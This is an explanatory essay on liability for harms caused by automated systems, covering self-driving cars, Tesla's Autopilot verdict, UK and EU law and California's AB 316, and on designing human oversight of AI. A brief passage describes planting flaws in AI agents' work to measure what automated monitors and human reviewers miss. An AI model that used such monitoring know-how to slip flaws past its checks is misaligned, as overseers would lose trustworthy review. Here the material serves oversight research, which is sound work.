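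**Vicarious liability** makes one party pay for wrongs committed by another acting on its behalf, usually an employee. The cyclist would have to prove that the employee was negligent while doing the company's work, but not that the company itself did anything wrong. When the van drives itself, there may be no such employee. The software isn't a legal person, so she would need to find a negligent employee, such as a technician who ignored a warning about the van.

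A company might try to avoid liability by presenting its software as independent. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) describes how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket to travel to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot.

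### When the driver must supervise

When a car that needs a supervising driver crashes, a court may have to weigh the driver's failure to supervise against the manufacturer's design.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026). Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon sued Tesla.

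In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, which left McGee with 67%. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), jurors awarded compensatory damages of $19.5 million to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

If the $42.6 million Tesla owes in compensation is 33% of the total, the jury valued the harm at about $129 million. McGee's share of the fault therefore reduced what Tesla owed by about $86 million, but the punitive damages were more than twice that reduction.

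In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla took the case to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The plaintiffs argue that the jury heard enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla blames McGee's recklessness rather than any defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending when the latter article was published on November 9.

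The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the verdict. If it won't, they want punitive damages limited to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million.

A driver's recklessness doesn't rule out a defect. If a car's design or name encourages people to stop watching the road, their inattention is a danger the manufacturer should have planned for. But a manufacturer can't reasonably be liable every time a driver ignores clear instructions. The dispute over McGee's crash is whether the car's design or name encouraged his inattention or he ignored clear instructions, and the jury evidently thought both were partly true. Prosecutors in the Uber case, by contrast, charged only the driver.

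### When the car drives itself

Britain has separate rules for cars that need no supervision. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if a vehicle on an official list causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay for the resulting injuries and most property damage.

If the delivery van were on the list, the cyclist would only have to show that it was driving itself and caused the accident, not that anyone was careless or that the van was defective. According to HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018), the insurer can pay her less if she was partly at fault, and can then claim the money back from anyone else who was liable, such as the manufacturer. The insurer therefore takes on the technical dispute about the software, which it can afford far better than she can.

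The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers criminal liability and safety regulation. It defines a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A car that depends on a supervising driver does not qualify, even if it steers itself.

Some self-driving cars will still have a "user-in-charge", a person who sits where they could take control but isn't controlling the car. If the car runs a red light, the user-in-charge commits no offence, because UK Parliament gave them immunity from offences that arise from the way the car drives. The immunity has limits:

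- It ends if the car asks the user to take over and they don't do so in the time allowed.
- It does not cover users who tamper with the car to make it drive itself where it isn't authorised to.
- It does not cover unpaid tolls, or illegal parking if the user gets out and leaves the car there.
- It does not cover the user's own condition or qualifications, so a drunk user could still be prosecuted.

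The car's request to take over must be noticeable and give the user enough time to respond, and the car must keep driving safely in the meantime. It must also cope safely if nobody responds. If it fails to do so and an offence results, the user keeps their immunity. Unlike the autopilot in Elish's example, the car doesn't meet its standard just by giving a warning.

However, the user must prove that the car was driving itself at the time, and the evidence may be in data that the manufacturer holds. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that compensation claims will often depend on the same data.

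In the UK, each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive itself safely and legally. The company must be competent, of good repute and financially sound. For journeys with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must also take general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The government can suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation, for example after a traffic infraction. Parliament also created monetary penalties for these companies and made it an offence to give false safety information or withhold it. Senior managers can be liable for these offences.

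Most of this is not yet in operation. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, which it had not done by October 2026 (techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*). The draft statement would require self-driving cars to be as safe as a careful and competent human driver. CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). A pilot scheme already permits cars with no human driver. These cars must be on the 2018 Act's list (Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road*), so the insurer's duty to pay applies to them.

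### The EU treats software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, covers many products besides cars. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market on or after 9 December 2026. An older directive still covers earlier products.

The revised directive expressly counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale, so a manufacturer can be responsible for what its software learns.

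The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Suppose the van hits the cyclist in France and she has a video of it turning into an occupied cycle lane. If this makes her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, since she might not understand a raw data log.

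The court will presume that the van was defective if any of these is true:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The van breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

Once she has established a defect, the court will also presume that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of that defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

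A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. This defence comes closest to Matthias's argument that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do. But the test is what anyone could have discovered, so the defence doesn't help a manufacturer that failed to look. Member states may abolish the defence for certain products. A manufacturer usually can't escape liability by arguing that a defect arose after sale if the defect came from software the manufacturer still controlled.

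The directive would do little for the cleaner who lost her housing payment. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to personal property or data, but not a wrongly refused benefit alone. It also places liability mainly on manufacturers and importers, so a claimant seeking compensation from an organisation that used the product carelessly must generally rely on national law.

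The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2022) describes it as common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so the rules for those claims still vary between countries.

### California bars one excuse

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, rules out the argument that Air Canada tried. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

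Under the law, the cyclist would still have to prove every element of her claim, including a breach of duty if she sued for negligence. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had won with the autonomy defence, so lawmakers were barring an argument that courts might have rejected anyway.

Technology and business groups worried that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), lets them present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

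Suppose the van's software had taught itself to cut across cycle lanes. The company couldn't defend itself by saying that the van made its own decision, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the van learning this, which may be almost as useful against a negligence claim. The cyclist could respond that the company should have foreseen that its software might learn *something* dangerous, and should have tested or monitored it.

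### Does liability encourage nominal reviewers?

A human reviewer who prevents no harm can still save a developer money, because a court may assign the reviewer part of the fault. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic software makes an error, a doctor misses it, and the patient suffers €1 million of harm. If a court divides the fault equally between the developer and the doctor, and each pays only their own share, the doctor's presence saves the developer €500,000. Similarly, in *Benavides*, Tesla paid compensation only for its 33% share of the fault.

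The EU directive removes much of this incentive for manufacturers. A third party's mistake does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the injured person, so the patient could recover the whole €1 million from the developer. National law might then let the developer recover part of it from the hospital.

An organisation gains less by blaming its own employee. If the delivery company pays someone to watch 200 vans remotely and she carelessly misses a danger, the company is generally liable for her negligence. Her role may make the cyclist's claim easier to prove, because the cyclist can show that she was inattentive instead of searching for an error in the software. That gives the company a reason to remove her, although a court might consider doing so negligent if she was the only safeguard. The incentive to keep a nominal reviewer is therefore strongest when the reviewer is a customer or works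 for another organisation.

Britain's 2024 Act could also encourage carmakers to keep drivers nominally in charge. A company that sells a car as needing constant supervision avoids the duties of an authorised self-driving entity, and its customers remain legally responsible for the driving. Marketing rules limit this strategy. In July 2026 the government proposed regulations to reserve words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" for authorised or listed vehicles (Department for Transport, *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles*, 2026). "Autopilot" is not one of the proposed reserved terms, but a separate offence covers marketing that is likely to make people think an unauthorised car can drive itself.

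These are predictions about how firms will respond to costs, and insurance, reputation and regulation could all change the result.

### The case for strict liability

Strict liability makes someone pay for harm even if nobody proves they were careless. Some forms, such as the British insurer rule, don't require proof of a defect either. Injured people then don't have to find someone to blame or understand the software, and having a nominal reviewer does little to protect the liable party from their claims.

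Strict liability can also encourage precautions that negligence law does not. Suppose a developer could spend £1 million to prevent 20 crashes that would cost £100,000 each. Under strict liability, it would owe £2 million if it didn't take the precaution. Under negligence, it would owe that money only if victims could prove that leaving out the precaution was careless, which is difficult when the technology is new and has no settled standards.

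The main objection to heavy liability is that it will discourage useful technology. US business groups argue that the *Benavides* verdict could stifle innovative products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability rewards companies for making safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both sides have a financial interest. The objection is stronger against large punitive awards, which are hard to predict, than against compensation that matches the harm.

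How much strict liability discourages a technology depends partly on what the technology replaces. Suppose a company's human drivers injure 100 people a year, and courts find them negligent in 80 of those cases. If self-driving vans would injure only 40 people, the company would pay for 40 injuries instead of 80, even under strict liability. But if the vans would injure 90, it would pay for 90 instead of 80, although ten fewer people would be hurt. Strict liability could then delay a modest improvement in safety, unless the same rule applied to vans with human drivers.

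## What must designers provide for oversight to work?

Liability gives developers and deployers a reason to prevent harm, but they also need to know how to make a reviewer useful. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions that a reviewer must meet to reduce a system's risks. She needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge to see what needs changing, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the job.

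### How a reviewer can fail each condition

A reviewer lacks **causal power** if nothing she does makes a relevant difference. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. If the caseworker clears the cleaner's claim on Monday, but the software flags it again overnight and a colleague confirms the suspension on Tuesday, her override has only delayed the suspension by a day.

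**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation to act well. The caseworker who sees only two monthly totals and a score doesn't have it. A list of paydays would be enough for her to clear the cleaner, even if she didn't understand how the software calculates its scores.

**Self-control** is the ability to choose an action and carry it out. Exhaustion or boredom can take it away. If watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, telling the reviewer to concentrate won't help.

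A reviewer with **fitting intentions** wants to reduce risk and gives proper weight to the people affected. A racist overseeing university admissions could meet the other three conditions and still override high rankings for applicants of colour. A more ordinary problem is a conflict of roles, such as when a caseworker must protect honest claimants but earns a bonus for every payment she stops.

Sterz and colleagues treat the first three conditions as those for moral responsibility. This makes it harder for an agency to blame its reviewers while claiming its oversight worked. If the caseworker could not have known about the paydays, she was not responsible for missing them, and the agency's oversight of those claims was ineffective.

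In a drone crash experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. The result concerns how responsible people felt, so it doesn't show that giving reviewers a choice prevents crashes.

Sterz and colleagues derive the four conditions from an analysis of what oversight is for, and deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough. The conditions can therefore help a designer find what is missing, but not decide how much of it to provide. Intentions are the hardest to design for. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* suggests that good intentions could be more likely when reviewers have a satisfying job and see their contribution as meaningful.

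### What can the person change?

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, describe a reviewer's power mathematically. They use the idea of an oracle machine, a theoretical computer that can pause, put a question to an outside source (the oracle), and continue with the answer. In their analysis the human is the oracle. A question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different results, leaving aside the option of stopping the machine altogether. This gives three classes of arrangement:

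| Class | What the person can do | At the benefit agency |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the process finish or stop it | The caseworker confirms a suspension or declines it |
| Endpoint action | Answer one real question, which settles the result | She chooses between full payment, reduced payment and suspension |
| Involved interaction | Answer several real questions while the machine works | She reports that the month had two paydays, and the software recalculates before asking its next question |

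These classes do not match the usual labels. The caseworker is in the loop because nothing happens until she confirms, but her monitoring is trivial because she cannot replace a suspension with another decision. "Trivial" describes her effect on the calculation, and Chiodo and colleagues still regard the power to stop a machine as crucial to safety.

The mathematics does not account for human limits. A route planner that asks a driver 20 yes-or-no questions could in principle list every combination of answers and let the driver choose at the end, but the list would have more than a million entries, too many for a person to review.

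Chiodo and colleagues generally prefer involved interaction, because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing and lets the person add information. But they warn that prolonged interaction can tire people and that many small exchanges may barely affect the result.

They claim that designers cannot avoid a trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it. If the caseworker only clicks "confirm", the record shows exactly what she contributed but little about why the software flagged the claim. If she answers six questions and the software recalculates after each, the record explains much more, but it is harder to tell whether a wrongful suspension came from her third answer or from what the software did with it.

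"Unavoidable" seems too strong. The theory of oracle machines doesn't measure responsibility, so the argument for that word is informal. If the agency kept the version of the software it used, it could run her claim again with one answer changed. If changing her third answer removed the suspension, that answer made a difference. The test would be less helpful if either of two wrong answers would have led to the suspension on its own.

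The simpler arrangement also makes responsibility look clearer than it is, because it shows who clicked but not who deserves blame. Chiodo and colleagues want courts to avoid making reviewers scapegoats. They suggest courts learn from British asbestos cases, where judges divided liability among employers according to the exposure at each workplace, even though nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease.

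### The Dagstuhl framework

A reviewer may also need help from people who can change the system. The framework by Gaube and colleagues grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. It separates the task layer, where people and software do the work, from the oversight layer, where people watch for risks and intervene. It includes real-time oversight, systemic oversight and compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts.

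People in each part of the oversight layer monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. They can also pass a problem on. For example, a caseworker who has cleared three people with two paydays could report the pattern to the manager responsible for systemic oversight, who could have the developer change the data. If the developer refused, a compliance officer could enforce the contract.

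According to the framework, monitoring can fail because information is unavailable or because the reviewer overlooks or misinterprets it. These failures need different remedies. If the paydays are missing, the developer must collect them, but if they are in small print at the bottom of the screen, a better layout may be enough. A caseworker who sees two paydays and assumes the claimant has a second job needs training.

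Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who did what showed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The trials showed that the template can expose gaps in a plan but did not measure whether reviewers caught more errors.

### Redesigning the agency's review

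The benefit agency's single caseworker has four minutes for each of her 120 daily flags, but a proper check takes 12. The agency could let the software clear a claim automatically when the declared pay, multiplied by the number of paydays, equals the employer's figure. This rule would clear the cleaner, whose two payments of £900 add up to the £1,800 her employer reported. A person would still have to approve every suspension. If the rule removed 40 flags a day, two caseworkers could check the other 80 properly. If one of them were ill, her 40 files would wait and those claimants would keep their payments. The agency would then pay some fraudulent claims for longer.

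Some experiments support sending people only the uncertain cases. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the machine proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the machine decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This method improved accuracy in certain classification tasks. But the probability is reliable only while new cases resemble the old ones, so a large employer's switch to four-weekly pay could make it unreliable.

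The caseworker's screen should show the paydays, but it is less clear whether she should see them before the software's score. Sterz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are less swayed by a machine if they think about the case first, but answering first did not help in the heart-sound trial. Even if the score were hidden, she would know the software had flagged the claim, because she receives only flagged claims. To prevent this, the agency would have to mix in unflagged claims and pay for the time she spent on them.

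Adding an explanation to the score could even make decisions worse. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose treatments for depression. Their accuracy fell when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation.

The agency should also make suspensions easy to stop and reverse. It could wait seven days between notifying a claimant and stopping the money, which would give the cleaner time to send her payslips. If it later discovered a mistake, a single command could restore her payments, send her the arrears, and prevent the software from flagging the same month again. Managers also need a way to halt one kind of suspension, such as those involving four-weekly pay, because they may hesitate too long if they can only switch off the whole system.

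When the caseworker disagrees with the software, her decision should take effect without a supervisor's permission. Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers may accept an output they believe is wrong if overriding it means filing a report. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used software that sorted job seekers into three groups. Advisers could officially override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Instead of requiring permission or a report for each override, the benefit agency could have a senior caseworker examine a random sample of both confirmations and overrides. If caseworkers kept overriding the same kind of flag, the developer would have to explain why the software produced it.

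These changes follow from known weaknesses in human review, but nobody has tested them together at a benefit agency. An agency that adopted them would need to measure whether they worked.

### Measuring whether review works

Airport security already uses planted errors. Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS recommends as a model, adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. The benefit agency could similarly add one fictitious claimant a day to each caseworker's 40 files. Keeping planted errors this rare would make the results less likely to overstate how alert caseworkers normally are. After ten weeks, a caseworker would have seen 50 fictitious claimants. If she caught 25, her true detection rate would probably be between 36% and 64%. That range is narrow enough to reveal a serious problem, but too wide to rank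 her against a colleague who caught 28.

The planted errors should resemble those the current software makes. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) reports that even untrained people could detect some false matches, but they detected fewer when the software used stricter security settings, because the remaining false matches were harder to recognise. Their performance also varied between algorithms with similar error rates. An agency should therefore repeat its test after a major update, even if the update made the software more accurate.

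A test of reviewers alone can miss errors that never reach them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws throughout the work of AI agents and counting those that neither automated monitors nor people catch. Suppose a company plants 100 flaws, its monitors pass 80 of them to reviewers, and the reviewers recognise 50. A test of the reviewers alone would count 30 missed flaws, but 50 got through.

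Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting errors, but warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that a measure can become less useful once people aim for it. If caseworkers' pay depended on the results, they might learn to recognise fictitious claimants instead of checking real ones more carefully.

Override rates are easier to collect but harder to interpret. An external audit found that Spanish police followed VioGén, software that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. Reviewers who override equally often can perform very differently. Suppose two caseworkers each review 100 claims flagged as fraudulent, five of them wrongly, and each overrides five flags. One overrides the five wrong flags. The other overrides one wrong flag and four correct ones, so she leaves four honest claimants without money and lets four fraudulent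 claims through. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) therefore recommends assessing the quality of overrides and whether reviewers were able to change the outcome.

To judge that quality, the agency could have a second caseworker review some files without seeing the score or the first caseworker's decision. Reviewing two of each caseworker's 40 daily files this way, at 12 minutes each, would take 24 minutes of a colleague's time. Disagreements would show which files need more investigation. Agreement would be weaker evidence because both caseworkers might lack the same fact, so the second should be free to phone the employer.

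Training can also include planted errors. The EDPS cites research showing that people who experience a system's failures during training can become less prone to automation bias. Green cites evidence that training cannot eliminate the bias, so an agency should measure what its reviewers do afterwards, not just record attendance.

### Pauses, rotation and practice for people who oversee agents

Mitchell and colleagues propose many ways to help people supervise AI agents, drawing mostly on research into older kinds of automation. They have not tested the full set with AI agents.

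Some of their proposals deliberately slow the user down. She might record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or have to say what evidence would change her mind. The agent might also stop before a consequential action and ask her to verify it explicitly. When the caseworker's agent tidies 300 files, it could correct postcodes without asking but pause before overwriting the field that records paydays, and show her the old and new values.

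Too many pauses would bring back approval fatigue, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. They also suggest letting an agent finish a unit of work and then present all its changes at once. This could help a user notice that two harmless-looking actions are dangerous together, but it suits only work she can undo.

Proposals for organisations include enforced breaks and rotating people between tasks. Rotation should limit fatigue, but it can also leave reviewers without knowledge of earlier requests. If two of an agent's requests are dangerous only in combination and go to different reviewers, both reviewers may miss the danger. The first would need to leave a record, and the second would need time to read it.

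Mitchell and colleagues also want reviewers to do the underlying task regularly without AI. A caseworker might assess 20 claims a month from payslips and bank statements. The colonoscopy studies don't establish how quickly skills fade, so nobody knows whether 20 claims would be enough. The practice would also show the agency how often its caseworkers make mistakes on their own.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations do not make these measures unnecessary, because people rarely study explanations in detail and no interface can make up for a reviewer who is exhausted or lacks the skills for the job.

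### Green's alternative

Green agrees that better design might improve human review, but thinks even perfect review can make a bad system look acceptable. Reviewers might correct every false match by a facial recognition system without addressing the objection that the police shouldn't be tracking people that way. He therefore wants governments to rely on what he calls institutional oversight instead of individual reviewers. An agency would have to justify an algorithm and win approval from the public or an elected body before using it in high-stakes decisions.

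The agency would first check whether the use crosses a "red line", such as a violation of human rights that greater accuracy could not fix. It would then consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement, and how trustworthy the algorithm is for the stakes involved:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
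| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm makes most or all decisions | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

One benefit system can belong in more than one part of the table because its tasks need different amounts of discretion. Adding up a claimant's wages needs little, while judging whether she meant to deceive the agency needs a lot.

If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must show by experiment that the combination improves decisions and that reviewers can do what it expects of them. Green would first test members of the public, who are cheaper to recruit, and then the professionals who will use the system. The agency would also have to plan how to monitor reviewers afterwards.

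In the second stage, the agency would publish its case and seek approval. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's permission before using surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could invite public comments and explain their responses.

Green's proposal would make it harder for leaders to shift blame onto staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. Yet he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Under the proposal, he would have had to defend choosing the system before officers used it.

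The proposed experiments take time and money, and a small council may have neither the staff nor the cases to run them. Delay can also hurt people if the existing process is worse. If new software would wrongly suspend 200 fewer claimants a year than caseworkers do, a year of testing would leave those 200 people without their payments. The agency could reduce that harm by running the software during the trial without letting it affect payments, and by holding its existing process to the same standard. Laboratory results may also be too optimistic, because a two-hour experiment can't measure how carefully a reviewer checks flags after confirming 10,000 of them.

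The justification could become a formality. An agency that has already bought a system has a strong incentive to design an easy test and write a reassuring report, and councillors may not know enough to challenge it. To guard against this, the agency could publish a standard for failure in advance. For example, it could promise to abandon the plan if caseworkers caught fewer than 35 of 50 planted errors, and have an outside body run the test. The EDPS describes a similar approach by the legal scholar Johann Laux, who calls it "institutionalised distrust". He recommends, among other things, limiting auditors' terms and publishing tests of human oversight. Neither Green nor Laux has shown that these procedures would prevent harmful systems from being approved.

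### What the agency still owes without case-by-case review

An agency that passed such a test might let its software suspend payments without a caseworker. It would still have to test each new version before use, including on people with unusual pay patterns. It would also have to keep auditing random decisions, since complaints reveal only the errors that claimants notice and have the energy to contest. The EDPS notes that an audit may come too late for the people in the sample and miss everyone outside it. The agency should therefore sample more heavily where errors would do the most harm.

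Claimants would need a way to appeal to someone who can consider new evidence and change the result. Appeals should be free, and payments should continue until the appeal is decided, because a claimant could otherwise lose their home before winning. The agency would also have to keep some trained caseworkers for appeals.

The agency has to correct mistakes even for people who never appeal. Suppose the software wrongly suspends payments to 800 people with four-weekly pay, and only 40 of them complain. Once the agency understands the mistake, it should find the other 760 itself, restore their payments and cover costs such as late-rent fees. It can do so only if it has kept its records and knows which version of the software it used for each claim.

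Finally, a named person must be able to stop the system. She should see the audits and appeals as they come in, and she should not need permission from the developer or a manager whose budget depends on the suspensions. Her deputy needs the same power when she is on holiday. The agency should also rehearse a shutdown, because she may be unable to stop the software in practice if nobody knows how to pay claimants without it.
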